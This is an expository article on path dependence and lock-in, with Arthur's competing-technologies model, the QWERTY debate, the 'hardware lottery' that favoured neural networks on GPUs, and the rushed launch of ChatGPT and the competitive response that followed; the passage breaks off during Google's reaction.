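# Path dependence and unpredictability in AI development

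## What path dependence is, and why it makes outcomes hard to predict

A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on the order of earlier events, including small ones, and not only on which of the available options is best. Economists developed the idea in the 1980s to explain why whole industries keep a technical standard long after the reasons for choosing it have gone, and others have since applied it to institutions, cities and trade. In artificial intelligence (AI), it raises the question of how much of the field's present form was inevitable. Several features of the field, from the chips AI runs on to how chatbots talk, became established within a few years and now look hard to change.

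Railway track shows how path dependence works. The rails lie 4 feet 8½ inches apart on more than half of the world's railway routes, although Douglas Puffert notes in his survey *Path dependence* that engineers have usually favoured a wider gauge. The spacing comes from a group of coal tramways near Newcastle, where horses pulled the carts. George Stephenson had gained his experience there, and he kept the same spacing when he built the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. Later lines copied it so that their trains could run on the existing track. Stephenson's rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches, and if they had won, much of the world might now use that gauge. The width is therefore contingent, meaning that it could easily have been different if some small event had changed. The fact that neighbouring railways share a width at all is closer to being overdetermined,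 meaning that it would have happened anyway, because a common gauge saves all of them money.

### Increasing returns and where they come from

In most textbook markets, an option becomes less attractive as more people adopt it, which keeps any one option from taking over. Economist W. Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) gives hydroelectric power as an example. The more of it a country builds, the fewer good dam sites remain and the more expensive the next dam becomes, so buyers turn to something else. Under increasing returns, an option instead becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. This creates a feedback loop, in which an effect strengthens its own cause. More users make a product more valuable, which attracts more users. The loop can end in lock-in, a state in which anyone who leaves the chosen path on their own loses more than they gain.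 Nobody then has a reason to go first, even though everyone might be better off if they all moved together.

Learning by use is one source of increasing returns, because engineers improve the designs they build often. The light-water nuclear reactor began as a power plant for submarines, and the Cold War value of demonstrating peaceful uses of nuclear power hurried it into civilian service. According to a 1990 study by Cowan that Puffert summarises, the experience gained from then on made it the rational choice for each new plant, although other designs might have proved better with the same amount of development. Network effects are another source of increasing returns, because each user gains from the number of other users, as a railway gains from neighbours with the same gauge. Complementary products have a similar but indirect effect, since track is useful only with wheels that fit it,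 and a video recorder only with films to play.

Sunk costs, money already spent that can't be recovered, are a weaker source of path dependence. An old machine stays in service as long as running it costs less than replacing it. Puffert calls this the most trivial form of path dependence, because it ends when the machine wears out. The effect is stronger when parts have to fit each other. None of the original track or rolling stock from Stephenson's time is still in use, but railways almost never replace all their track and wheels at once, so each new piece has to match the old ones around it.

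Shared expectations can also create path dependence. When Sony's Betamax and JVC's VHS competed as home video formats in the 1970s and 1980s, manufacturers and distributors switched to VHS partly because they saw others doing so and concluded that it would win. Arthur thought such beliefs could be self-fulfilling even when people had very little basis for them.

### Arthur's model of two competing technologies

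Economists had long known that increasing returns tend to leave one winner. Alfred Marshall had shown this for firms with falling costs, but he could say only that the winner would be whichever firm first got a good start. Arthur's contribution was to model the adopters one at a time. He published the model in 1989 in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, which has more than 13,000 citations by Scott Page's count. The 1983 paper contains a first version.

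The model has two technologies, A and B, which anyone may use and which no company owns or promotes. Adopters arrive one after another. Each has to choose on arrival and keeps what they chose. Half of them lean towards A and half towards B, and they turn up in random order, so that the next arrival is as unpredictable as a coin toss. What an adopter gets from a technology is a fixed amount for taste plus a bonus for every earlier adopter of the same technology. With a taste gap of 2 and a bonus of 0.1, the payoffs are these:

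| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Adopter who leans to A | 10 + 0.1 × earlier adopters of A | 8 + 0.1 × earlier adopters of B |
| Adopter who leans to B | 8 + 0.1 × earlier adopters of A | 10 + 0.1 × earlier adopters of B |

For someone who prefers B, B is initially worth 2 more than A. That advantage shrinks by 0.1 for each adopter by which A leads, so the two technologies are worth the same to this person when A leads by 20, and A is worth more beyond that. People who prefer A already have no reason to switch. Once A's lead exceeds 20, every new adopter therefore picks A, which increases the lead further. Likewise, every new adopter picks B once B's lead exceeds 20.

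Until one technology gets that far ahead, people follow their own tastes, and the lead goes up or down by one with each arrival. Mathematicians call this a random walk with "absorbing barriers", meaning that it stops when either technology leads by 21. If the lead starts at zero and is equally likely to move either way, the walk takes 21 × 21 = 441 adoptions on average to stop, assuming that an adopter who faces an exact tie follows their own taste. The number varies widely between runs. Half finish within about 335 adoptions, and roughly one in thirteen goes on past 1,000.

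Anyone following market shares would see a close race at the moment of lock-in. If lock-in comes after exactly 441 adoptions, the winner has 231 users and the loser 210, a split of about 52 to 48. But under the model's rules, no later arrival will ever choose the loser.

An observer who knows all the payoffs can be certain that one technology will take over, but at the start each is equally likely to win. The odds shift as adoptions come in. If A leads by x adoptions, its chance of winning is (21 + x)/42, which is 62% for a lead of 5 and 74% for a lead of 10. (*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* applies this old formula from the theory of gambling, but prints the result with A and B exchanged.) Forecasts therefore improve with time, but they become reliable only when one technology has almost won.

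Arthur's adopters are rational and well informed, and the observer knows everything about them except the order in which they arrive. Arthur calls such unknowns "historical small events", which he defines as the events and conditions that lie outside the observer's knowledge. He adds in a footnote that complete knowledge of the world would make even dice predictable. Unpredictability in his sense therefore depends on what the observer knows, and an observer with a list of the arrivals could predict the winner from the start.

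Without the bonus, the small events still happen but no longer affect the long-run outcome. Everyone follows their own taste, and after 10,000 adoptions the typical lead is about 100, which puts the leader's share at 50.5%. If the process runs again with a different order of arrivals, the shares come out nearly the same. Probability theorists call such a process ergodic, meaning that its long-run behaviour does not depend on its past. Paul David, an economic historian who founded the subject with Arthur, uses this property in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* (2000) to define path dependence strictly. A path-dependent process is one that is not ergodic, so the distribution of its possible long-run outcomes changes with its history.

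He also objects to the common confusion of path dependence with chaos theory, the study of systems in which a tiny difference at the start grows into a large one under fixed rules. Page also separates the two. In Arthur's model, every run starts from the same point, with zero adopters on each side, and the differences arise during the run.

Neither technology in the worked example is better for everyone, so it hardly matters to the population as a whole which one wins. Arthur built a variant in which it does matter, with adopters who are all alike. Technology A starts with a return of 10 and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while B starts at 4 and gains 0.3. The first adopter chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and everyone after that chooses A too. After 90 adoptions A's return is 19, whereas B's would have been 31 after the same number. Each person chose sensibly, but the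 result is poor. The outcome is still predictable, and because the adopters are all alike, their order of arrival makes no difference, so this is not path dependence in David's sense either. Much of the later dispute between economists was about this variant.

The model also shows how large a subsidy it would take to get people to choose B again once A is ahead. In the first example, when A leads by 30, someone who leans to B gets 1 more from A than from B, so a subsidy of just over 1 would persuade them to choose B. When A leads by 100, the subsidy has to exceed 8. A subsidy below the required amount changes nobody's choice, and Arthur warned that a large one may drive out the leading technology and leave the market as one-sided as before.

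### The same market, run eight times

Nobody can rerun history to check whether VHS would win again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) got round this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by running several copies of a small market side by side. Their website offered 48 songs by practically unknown bands. The 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a website popular with teenagers, could listen to a song, rate it from one to five stars and then download it for free.

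A fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The computer randomly assigned the rest to one of eight "worlds", each with about 700 people, where they could also see how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world had the same songs, all counts started at zero, and the groups differed only by chance. Each song's share of downloads among the participants who saw no counts served as a measure of its quality.

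In the first of two experiments, with 7,149 people in the last months of 2004, each visitor saw the songs in a grid with a different random arrangement. In the second, with 7,192 people up to March 2005, visitors to the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top.

In both experiments, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular in all eight worlds than in the group without counts. The worlds also differed in which songs became hits. Salganik and colleagues measured this by the average gap in a song's market share between two worlds. Luck alone would produce some gap, since each world in the first experiment had only about 830 downloads, or 17 a song. To estimate how much, they split the group without counts into random halves 1,000 times and measured the gap between the halves. The gap between worlds was reliably larger than this, and it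 was larger still in the second experiment. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but a song in between could finish almost anywhere.

This is direct evidence that knowing the products and the customers is not enough to predict the winner. It also suggests why people think otherwise afterwards. Within any one world, visitors seemed to agree about which songs were good, so the hits looked deserved. Only a comparison with the other seven worlds shows how much of that agreement was due to chance.

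The change in results from the first experiment to the second is harder to interpret. Sorting the songs made other people's choices more visible, but it also put the leading songs where anyone would click first, so position on the page may explain part of the added effect. The share of female participants also rose from 36% to 74%, although Salganik and colleagues doubt that this mattered much. They expect social influence to be far stronger outside the laboratory, where advertising and reviews add to it. The experiments show early luck growing into large differences, but they don't show lock-in, because a free download committed visitors to nothing and they had nothing to lose by ignoring the counts. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how a better option can recover from a small minority. If enough people resist the crowd and choose what is best, their choices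 give others a reason to do the same.

### The keyboard dispute

The most famous real case is the QWERTY keyboard, which is also the one economists have disputed most. According to Arthur, the inventor Christopher Sholes found in 1873 that keys in alphabetical order made his typewriter jam, so he rearranged them so that on most words the typing bars came up from different directions. The Remington sewing-machine factory in New York made about 1,000 of these machines. David made the layout famous among economists in 1985. In his account, which Puffert sets out, QWERTY won largely because typing schools and manuals happened to teach eight-finger touch-typing on it first. Offices bought the machine that trained typists could use, and learners then learned the layout that offices had. The layout stayed even though the mechanism that jammed soon went out of use. A rival from the 1930s, the Dvorak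 keyboard, never became widely used, despite experiments that seemed to show it was much faster.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 by showing that the experiments behind the large claims for Dvorak were dubious. They cited ergonomic studies that put its advantage at 2 to 6% at most. In the tests they trusted, retraining a QWERTY typist could never pay for itself. They also noted that typists on other keyboards had won well-known speed contests and that the early manufacturers had competed fiercely, and they inferred that QWERTY must have been as good as any rival then available.

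Puffert, whose sympathies are mostly with David, accepts the point about retraining. He is less impressed by the historical part of the reply, which did not deal with the typing schools at the centre of David's explanation. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that makers of other keyboards could have taught their customers to type, but produced no evidence that they did so in the years that mattered. Puffert also cites the ergonomics specialist Donald Norman, who estimated the loss at about 10%. All these figures are well below the 35% that Arthur had repeated in 1983. QWERTY is therefore poor evidence that history can leave the world with a very bad technology. It is better evidence that small events can decide which of several tolerable technologies the world gets, though nobody has established how much of the early teaching came from schools and how much from suppliers.

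In 1995 Liebowitz and Margolis turned to theory and separated harmless lock-in from costly lock-in by defining three degrees of path dependence. In the first degree, history determines which of several equally good options prevails, such as the side of the road on which a country drives. The second degree covers outcomes that people come to regret but could not have foreseen, or that would cost more to change than the change is worth. Only the third degree, a worse outcome that people could have avoided or could still correct at a profit, is a real market failure. They doubted that anyone had found an example, because such a failure would also be a business opportunity.

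Arthur's variant with the slow starter B illustrates their argument. Suppose a company owns B. It must offer the first customer a subsidy of 6 to match A, the second 5.7, and each later customer 0.3 less than the one before. After twenty customers and a total outlay of 63, people choose B without a subsidy. Since B is eventually worth far more to each user than A would be, the company can raise its price and recover the money. This argument is good when somebody owns the better technology and knows that it is better. Puffert points out that most of the disputed cases don't meet the second condition. Nobody knows the payoffs when the first customers choose. Kenneth Arrow, in a foreword to Arthur's collected papers, had limited the model to situations of this kind, in which people form their expectations on little information.

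In his later answer, David set aside the facts about keyboards and attacked the classification. He argued that the three degrees sort outcomes by efficiency, whereas path dependence describes how a process arrives at an outcome, good or bad. He also thought that Liebowitz and Margolis had defined the third degree so narrowly that hardly anything could fall into it, because reasonable people would already have made any move that benefited everybody after all the costs of arranging it. Those costs also result partly from earlier choices. His example was the work done before 2000 on old software that might have malfunctioned at the turn of the century. Firms counted the repairs as productive investment, although different program and data formats chosen decades earlier would have made them trivial.

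David seems to have the stronger argument about definitions, but that doesn't settle how large the losses are in practice. Puffert's strongest example is the very small coal wagons that British railways used until the middle of the twentieth century. Scott estimated that modern wagons owned by the railways would have saved about 56% of operating costs, with a return to society of about 24% a year. But collieries owned many of the old wagons, the law protected those owners, and a railway would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. They disappeared after the state nationalised both the mines and the railways. Even this case may not qualify as third-degree path dependence, since Scott did not estimate what it would have cost to change the law earlier. If it is second-degree instead, then second-degree path dependence can also cause large losses.

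### Three claims that often travel together

People who say a technology "took on a life of its own" may mean that nobody could have predicted it, that its growth fed further growth, or that nobody could have stopped or steered it. These claims are easy to confuse, but each can be true while the others are false.

A development can be self-reinforcing and still be perfectly predictable. When Arthur's adopters are identical, they all choose A. Each choice makes A more attractive to the next adopter, but an observer could have predicted the result beforehand. Compact discs also had strong network effects. Their suppliers saw that one standard would prevail and agreed on it before they began to sell, so there was no gamble over the format.

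A development can also be unpredictable without a feedback loop. Without the bonus in Arthur's model, A and B are still equally likely to be ahead after 10,000 adoptions, even though no adopter has influenced any other. This kind of chance is not enough to explain large surprises, but experts' failure to foresee a development is not by itself a sign that a feedback loop drove it.

Lack of control is also distinct from unpredictability. Nobody can alter the tides, but almanacs list them years ahead. A self-reinforcing and unpredictable process can still leave plenty of room for deliberate action. The early lead of VHS owed much to decisions at JVC, which shared the format with several large competitors and chose a tape long enough for a football game, while Sony chose a smaller cassette. David stresses that the people who start such processes usually act deliberately and with an eye to profit,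 but do not foresee the larger system that others will build on their choices. The Remington engineers, for example, did not foresee touch-typing manuals. Outsiders can also influence the process. In another artificial music market, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008) found that distorted information about popularity weakened the link between songs' appeal and their popularity, and reduced downloads overall.

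Whether a process is beyond control depends on who is trying to control it. A farmer cannot fight pests with predatory insects while pesticide drifts over from neighbouring fields, but all the farmers in a district could make the change together. Parliament had the power to get rid of the small coal wagons, which no railway company could do alone. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009), in *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories*, reach a similar view from simulations of Arthur's model. Once a technology had won, even very large changes in the strength of the network effects would not normally dislodge it, and when they pushed the changes further, the market tended to tip all the way to the rival. They argue that escaping lock-in generally requires a third force besides the market and the technology, such as political decisions. This view differs greatly from technological determinism,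 which holds that technology follows its own course and that human choices change it little.

The three claims also need different evidence. Showing that something was unpredictable requires forecasts from before the event, because almost any winner looks obvious in hindsight. Showing that it was self-reinforcing requires an explanation of how each adoption made the next one more likely, and rapid growth alone is not enough. The best evidence that nobody could have steered a development would be a case in which someone with the means and the will to change its course tried and failed. Such attempts are rarer than one might expect, and where nobody tried, the claim remains largely untested.

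## Graphics chips and neural networks: how hardware narrowed AI research

AI researchers tend to choose methods that run fast on the chips they can buy, and chip makers design for the methods researchers already use, so each choice reinforces the other. Neural networks, which are programs made up of layers of simple units with adjustable connections between them, have gained the most from this feedback loop. The loop began with graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that engineers had developed for video games.

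### Why the same chips suit games and neural networks

A video game stores a three-dimensional object as a long list of corner points. To turn the object, the computer multiplies the coordinates of every point by the same small grid of numbers, called a matrix. The calculation for each point doesn't depend on the others, so a chip with thousands of simple arithmetic units can work on thousands of points at once. An ordinary processor has a few much more capable units, which are better at long calculations where each step depends on the last.

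The arithmetic of a neural network has the same form. Each unit in a layer multiplies every input by a number called a weight and adds up the results. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units has a million weights, so a batch of 1,000 pictures takes a billion multiplications, none of which depends on the result of another. Large matrices also help, because fetching numbers from memory often takes a chip longer than multiplying them. In this example the chip needs only two million numbers, a million weights and a million inputs, and uses each a thousand times.

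Other methods gain less from graphics chips. A decision tree, for instance, sorts examples by a series of questions. Each question depends on the previous answer, and different examples follow different branches, so thousands of units that all perform the same operation are much less useful.

Researchers had known how to train networks with several layers since the 1980s. But neural networks had fallen out of favour by the early 2000s, according to *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history of the field based on interviews and publication counts. Training them on ordinary processors was slow and often failed, and special parallel chips cost too much to build. Andrew Ng and his students then showed that Nvidia's GPUs could train them far faster.

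The turning point came in 2012, when a network called AlexNet won the ImageNet competition, in which programs had to name the objects in photographs. Its error rate was more than ten percentage points lower than any competitor's. Its design was almost the same as that of LeNet, a 1989 network, but GPUs let its makers expand the design from three hidden layers and about 10,000 adjustable numbers to eight layers and 60 million adjustable numbers.

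### Networks built for chips, and chips built for networks

GPUs suited some neural networks better than others. Before 2017, the usual design for language was the recurrent network, which reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and keeps a running summary. Each summary depends on the previous one, so they must be computed in order, which leaves much of a GPU idle.

The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, removed this wait. Each token draws information directly from the tokens before it, through an operation called attention, and during training the chip can do this for all tokens at once. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, credit this change with making highly parallel training possible. But the number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the text's length, so a text ten times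 as long needs a hundred times as many. On long texts a transformer does more arithmetic than a recurrent network, but in a form that GPUs handle well.

Chip makers then began designing hardware for neural networks. Google designed its own chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), around matrix multiplication. Nvidia added dedicated matrix units to its data-centre chips in 2017, and in 2022 it gave its H100 chip a feature called the Transformer Engine. Computer architects writing for SIGARCH, their professional association, describe modern chips as exceptionally good at the operations that commercial neural networks need. This makes it harder for researchers to pursue ideas that need different operations, because they have to compete with methods that chips are designed to run.

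### The hardware lottery

The computer scientist Sara Hooker named this problem in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). A research idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Her oldest example is Charles Babbage, who designed a programmable mechanical computer in the 1830s. Nobody could make its parts precisely enough, and engineers had to work out the same principles again in the twentieth century. Neural networks had what she calls their "lost decades" because they also lacked suitable hardware. She illustrates how much the right chip matters by comparing a 2012 Google project, which needed 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network to recognise cats, with one that did the same task a year later on four GPUs. Software also held neural networks back, because LISP and Prolog, the favoured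 programming languages of earlier AI research, were good for manipulating logical statements but awkward for the arithmetic of neural networks.

These examples show that bad hardware can delay a good idea for decades. Hooker worries that hardware suited to one idea may now keep a better idea from getting a fair trial. Her main evidence is the capsule network, an image-recognition design that relies on operations GPUs and TPUs perform inefficiently. Its supporters had trouble testing it at a useful size. But nobody knows whether it would have done better on other chips, and Hooker accepts that such questions are hard to answer.

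*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) gives a newer possible example, text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and refines it repeatedly instead of writing one token after another. The concern is that chips optimised for transformers could lead researchers to neglect this approach. However, many text diffusion models are themselves built from transformers, which weakens the example.

Researchers also have some influence over which chips get built. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for new kinds of chips before the chips are widely available, which would give manufacturers a reason to build them. Google did something similar when it designed a chip for the networks it wanted to run.

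### How benchmarks rewarded one approach

Koch and Peterson trace the narrowing of AI research to a funding decision unrelated to chips. In the mid-1980s, after costly disappointments with AI systems built from hand-written rules, the US military research agency DARPA wanted proof that its money was producing results. Allen Sears, a programme manager, proposed that research teams compete on a shared test, now called a benchmark, using data they had not seen before, and that the most accurate program win the grant.

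In the first competition, a 1987 speech recognition contest, a statistical method narrowly beat a rule-based system. It won clearly the following year, when five more teams took part. Linguists had dismissed the method as "dumb engineering", but it could still win because a benchmark score doesn't depend on whether experts like the theory behind a program. This kept the field fairly open for about 25 years. Neural networks, decision trees, support vector machines and several other families of methods were all reasonably competitive, because data and computing power were still too scarce for any one of them to dominate.

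GPUs and large datasets ended that balance. Koch and Peterson estimated publication rates for different methods from 1993 to 2018. They found that work on neural networks surged in 2013, while work on other methods stayed level and so became a smaller share of a fast-growing field. They attribute the change to the incentives benchmarks create. Researchers need a record score to publish in the best places, and the safest way to get one is to slightly improve the current best model. Making a neural network and its dataset bigger was even more dependable. A scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computation guarantees at least some improvement, whereas a conceptual breakthrough is unpredictable.

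Their explanation of why neural networks stayed ahead is convincing. It explains less about why they got ahead in the first place, since the same contests would have rewarded any method that improved so reliably with size. The contests also measured little except accuracy, so a method got no credit for needing far less data or for making decisions people could follow.

### Has AI research become narrower?

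In *A narrowing of AI research?* (2022), Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos tried to measure the change. They downloaded 1.84 million papers posted to the preprint site arXiv up to August 2020 and picked out the AI papers by subject category and vocabulary. They then used a program to group the words of the abstracts into 750 topics, and discarded 193 as too general or too hard to interpret.

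They measured diversity in three ways. The first, balance, is high when papers are spread evenly over topics. The second, named after the economist Martin Weitzman, adds up how different the topics are and ignores how many papers each one has. The third, the Rao–Stirling index, combines the two. It multiplies each pair of topics' shares of the papers by the distance between them, then adds up the results, counting each pair in both orders. If a field has two topics at a distance of 1, an even split of papers gives 0.5, while a split of 90 to 10 gives 0.18.

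Balance and the Rao–Stirling index rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. Weitzman's measure flattened earlier in most versions. Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with other ways of selecting papers and finding topics, and again saw a rise and then a plateau, with a decline in some versions.

Surprisingly for a study of narrowing, diversity rose most in the years when neural networks took over, probably because the topics mix methods with applications, such as medical scans and online advertising. When one method spreads to many new uses, the number of active topics grows even as the variety of methods shrinks. The plateau is therefore weak evidence about methods. Koch and Peterson's counts separate the methods, so they are better evidence that neural networks crowded out the rest.

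Klinger and colleagues found that, in repeated samples of 1,000 papers, research involving private firms was less diverse on every measure. Firms concentrated on language, vision, recommendation systems and the hardware for large networks, and did less work on health, ethics and methods outside deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers). Papers involving a company also had about twice as many citations as others, even after the researchers allowed for year, topic and the number of institutions.

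A further comparison of 188 organisations gave less clear results. Only five of its eighteen estimates of the difference between companies and other institutions are statistically distinguishable from zero, although all five point to narrower research at companies. Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, which work closely with industry, were among the institutions with the narrowest research. None of this shows that companies caused the rest of the field to narrow, since they may have joined the most promising work. The OECD summarises the study for policymakers in *Is there a narrowing of AI research?* and concedes that concentration might save effort that researchers would otherwise waste on dead ends.

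Later measurements suggest that the trend has continued. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. For each year, they compared pairs of papers from the same discipline, measuring the distance between them by how little their words and technical terms overlapped. The average distance hardly changed in physics and mathematics. In computer science it fell at a nearly constant rate, slowing slightly after 2021. They attribute this fall to the discipline's convergence on deep learning and generative AI. However, their figures cover all of computer science, so part of the fall may only mean that AI now makes up more of the discipline.

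AI researchers still change topics quickly. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) examined 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences. Until 2022, fewer than 340 a year dealt with language models. In 2025, 3,720 did, or 19% of that year's papers. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, rose from about 128 in 2022 to about 2,101 in 2025. Language models and diffusion models are both neural networks and run on the same chips. If AI research is locked in, it is to neural networks in general, and within that field its direction can change in two or three years.

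Such changes are also hard to predict. Khanbayov and Kurban looked in publication patterns for early signs that a topic would surge, and tested those signs on the surges of 2023 to 2025. Of the topics their method flagged, 27% later surged, compared with 13.5% of all topics.

### What has become of the alternatives

The transformer has changed surprisingly little. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, last updated in April 2026, Raschka finds that leading open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are structurally very similar to GPT-2 from 2019.

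The transformer's best-known rivals are state-space models. Like older recurrent networks, they carry a summary of fixed size, so the computation needed to read a text grows only in proportion to its length. Unlike those networks, they can be trained in parallel, because their designers found a way to rearrange the calculation. They are weak at retrieving exact details, since the summary doesn't keep every token. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of these designs, reports that recent versions have narrowed the gap with transformers. It also describes how the designers of Mamba-2, one of these models, worked out a formal connection between state-space models and attention.

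Developers have mostly combined the two approaches. In Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, three out of every four layers keep a running summary and the fourth uses full attention, so the model can still look up individual tokens (Raschka, *Hybrid Attention*). Tan and colleagues examined 59 model releases up to September 2026 and found such hybrids increasingly common. Among the 11 strong open-weight models they compared, direct retrieval of tokens had a lasting role.

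Olmo Hybrid, released in March 2026, allowed an unusually clean comparison because it is almost identical to an earlier transformer, Olmo 3, except for its design. One of its developers reports in Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* that it was about twice as efficient in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The advantage disappeared in the next stage, reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. The free software for running hybrids was so much less mature than the software for transformers that this stage took more computing power than it had for the old design.

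This is a current case of Hooker's lottery, in which software is the obstacle. But the same developer expected the tools to need only another three to six months of work, and Alibaba, Nvidia and IBM had already released hybrids. A company that adopts one can keep its chips, its data and even attention. The switch is much cheaper than changing a railway's gauge, but it also keeps most of the established approach. The architectures of the leading closed models are not public, and the developer gave about even odds that at least one of the top three contains recurrent layers.

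Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Google held more AI computing capacity than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) attributes over 60% of total capacity to Nvidia's chips and most of the rest to Google's and Amazon's. TPUs are a real alternative to buying from Nvidia, but Google designed them for matrix multiplication, so they don't free researchers from depending on that operation. The enormous spending on new data centres goes largely to these two kinds of chip.

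### Would other hardware have led to neural networks too?

The rise of neural networks depended on an accident, in the sense that nobody bought graphics cards in the 1990s to advance AI. According to the OECD essay, other techniques might have prevailed without GPUs.

Hooker's cat example, however, suggests that the shift to neural networks didn't depend on video games. In 2012 Google was already training a large neural network on ordinary processors, and it could afford to continue. Without video games the shift would probably have come later and cost more, but companies with huge amounts of data would still have had a reason to make it. Andrej Karpathy, in *Nature of progress in Deep Learning* (2022), also plays down any single cause. He credits AlexNet's success largely to the thousands of engineers who made chips faster and disks bigger, and to the services that supplied and labelled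 the photographs. On this view, any cheap parallel hardware would have worked.

*New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives another reason to think neural networks were a likely outcome. It argues that because the human brain is a neural network, an AI with human abilities will very probably be one too. The brain shows that neural networks can reach that level, but not that other methods would fail, and artificial networks resemble the brain only loosely.

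Neural networks around 2005 may also have been like the slow starter in Arthur's model, which could win only with a subsidy. They did no better than their rivals on small datasets but gained more from large ones, and gamers unknowingly paid the subsidy. If so, GPUs may have kept AI from settling on an approach with less potential. Hooker's concern would then apply mainly to any approach that is now where neural networks were around 2005.

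Which account is right depends on how much the rival methods would have improved on hardware that suited them. Koch and Peterson write that other methods could not use GPUs or large datasets as fully as neural networks could. If support vector machines gain little from more data on any chip, chance decided only the timing of neural networks' success, but if they merely ran badly on GPUs, chance may have decided which method won. To find out, researchers would have to give the older methods comparable engineering effort and suitable chips, then measure how their accuracy rises with data and computing power.

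The Olmo developers ran a small version of this test among neural networks, training five designs at several sizes. The best was a hybrid that included a recent type of recurrent layer called Gated DeltaNet. A model made only of these layers came second, the standard transformer third, and two designs based on Mamba-2 last. A purely recurrent network can therefore beat a transformer on today's chips, which makes the transformer's long dominance look more contingent than that of neural networks as a whole. But the successful recurrent layer is years newer than the transformer, and its designers had GPUs in mind.

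No one has run a comparable test of the methods that faded after 2013. Astral Codex Ten argues that leading AI companies won't risk new approaches while larger versions of current models keep improving, and they have even less reason to pay for a fair trial of the old methods.

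## The launch of ChatGPT and the race that followed

By the autumn of 2022, Google, DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all trained large transformers to hold conversations. Meta had released its chatbot to little interest, and the others had mostly kept theirs private. On 30 November, OpenAI released one for free on the web as ChatGPT. Within ten weeks, Google and Microsoft had announced rival products.

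### Why OpenAI released it when it did

OpenAI already sold its language models to software developers, but it learned little from this about what ordinary users wanted. According to *Nick Turley on ChatGPT*, a summary of an interview with the product's head, changing a model also broke the developers' applications, which slowed improvement. A team of volunteers spent a couple of months on prototypes for narrow jobs, such as helping with meetings or writing code. Testers kept trying to use them for other things, so the team decided to offer something general. In its announcement, OpenAI (2022) said it was releasing ChatGPT to get users' feedback.

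Fear of competition helps explain OpenAI's hurry to release ChatGPT, which the wish for feedback does not. *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Picciano, 2023) reprints a New York Times column by Kevin Roose, who had spoken to current and former employees. According to the column, OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-4, in early 2023, along with a few chatbots. In mid-November 2022, executives, some of whom feared that a rival would release a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready, told staff to put one out in two weeks using an older model. ChatGPT went live thirteen days later.

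Staff who spoke on the record for The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) recalled that some colleagues wanted to wait for GPT-4, or at least for a more polished product. John Schulman, a co-founder, had the deciding vote and chose to launch early. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed, and both thought it important to get AI into people's hands quickly. That belief would have justified a launch at almost any time, so fear of rivals better explains the two-week deadline.

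The night before ChatGPT's launch, the decision to release it was still in doubt. On OpenAI's own podcast (OpenAI, 2025), Mark Chen, by then the company's chief research officer, recalled that co-founder Ilya Sutskever had asked the model ten hard questions and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable.

### What the staff expected, and what happened

The Verge reports that most guesses in an internal OpenAI poll were between 10,000 and 50,000 users, and that colleagues called a suggestion of one million wildly optimistic. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) quotes another account, in which employees bet on the number of users in the first week and nobody bet on more than 100,000.

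OpenAI's preparations support these recollections, though people may exaggerate their earlier surprise once they know the outcome. OpenAI launched ChatGPT just before a holiday and soon ran out of GPUs and database connections. Turley said he would never have chosen that week if he had expected a hit.

There were good reasons to expect little from ChatGPT's launch. The underlying model had been available to developers for months. OpenAI had demonstrated a chatbot at a Microsoft conference earlier that year and attracted almost no attention. Meta's BlenderBot had flopped, and Meta had withdrawn Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days. Only about 10% of the roughly 50 friends and relatives who tried the ChatGPT prototype used it every day. The team later took that as a sign of lasting appeal, but before the launch it could just as easily have suggested that the appeal would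 fade.

ChatGPT passed one million users within five days. After two months it had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day, according to Roose's column, whereas Instagram took nearly a year to reach 10 million users. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, trusts Roose's figure more than the 100 million that also circulated at the time, because Roose's came from people who had seen the internal numbers, while the other came from a firm that estimates web traffic partly from browser extensions. Weekly users reached 300 million by December 2024 and, according to *Inside ChatGPT* in Lenny's Newsletter, 700 million by August 2025.

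### How rivals responded

Google had the most to lose, since people might ask a chatbot their questions instead of using a search engine. It also had its own chatbot, built on LaMDA. But at a staff meeting in December, executives said that such systems were too biased and unreliable to replace search, as *Google won’t launch ChatGPT rival because of ‘reputational risk’* (2022) reported. Jeff Dean, the head of AI, said that wrong answers would harm Google more than they would harm a small startup.

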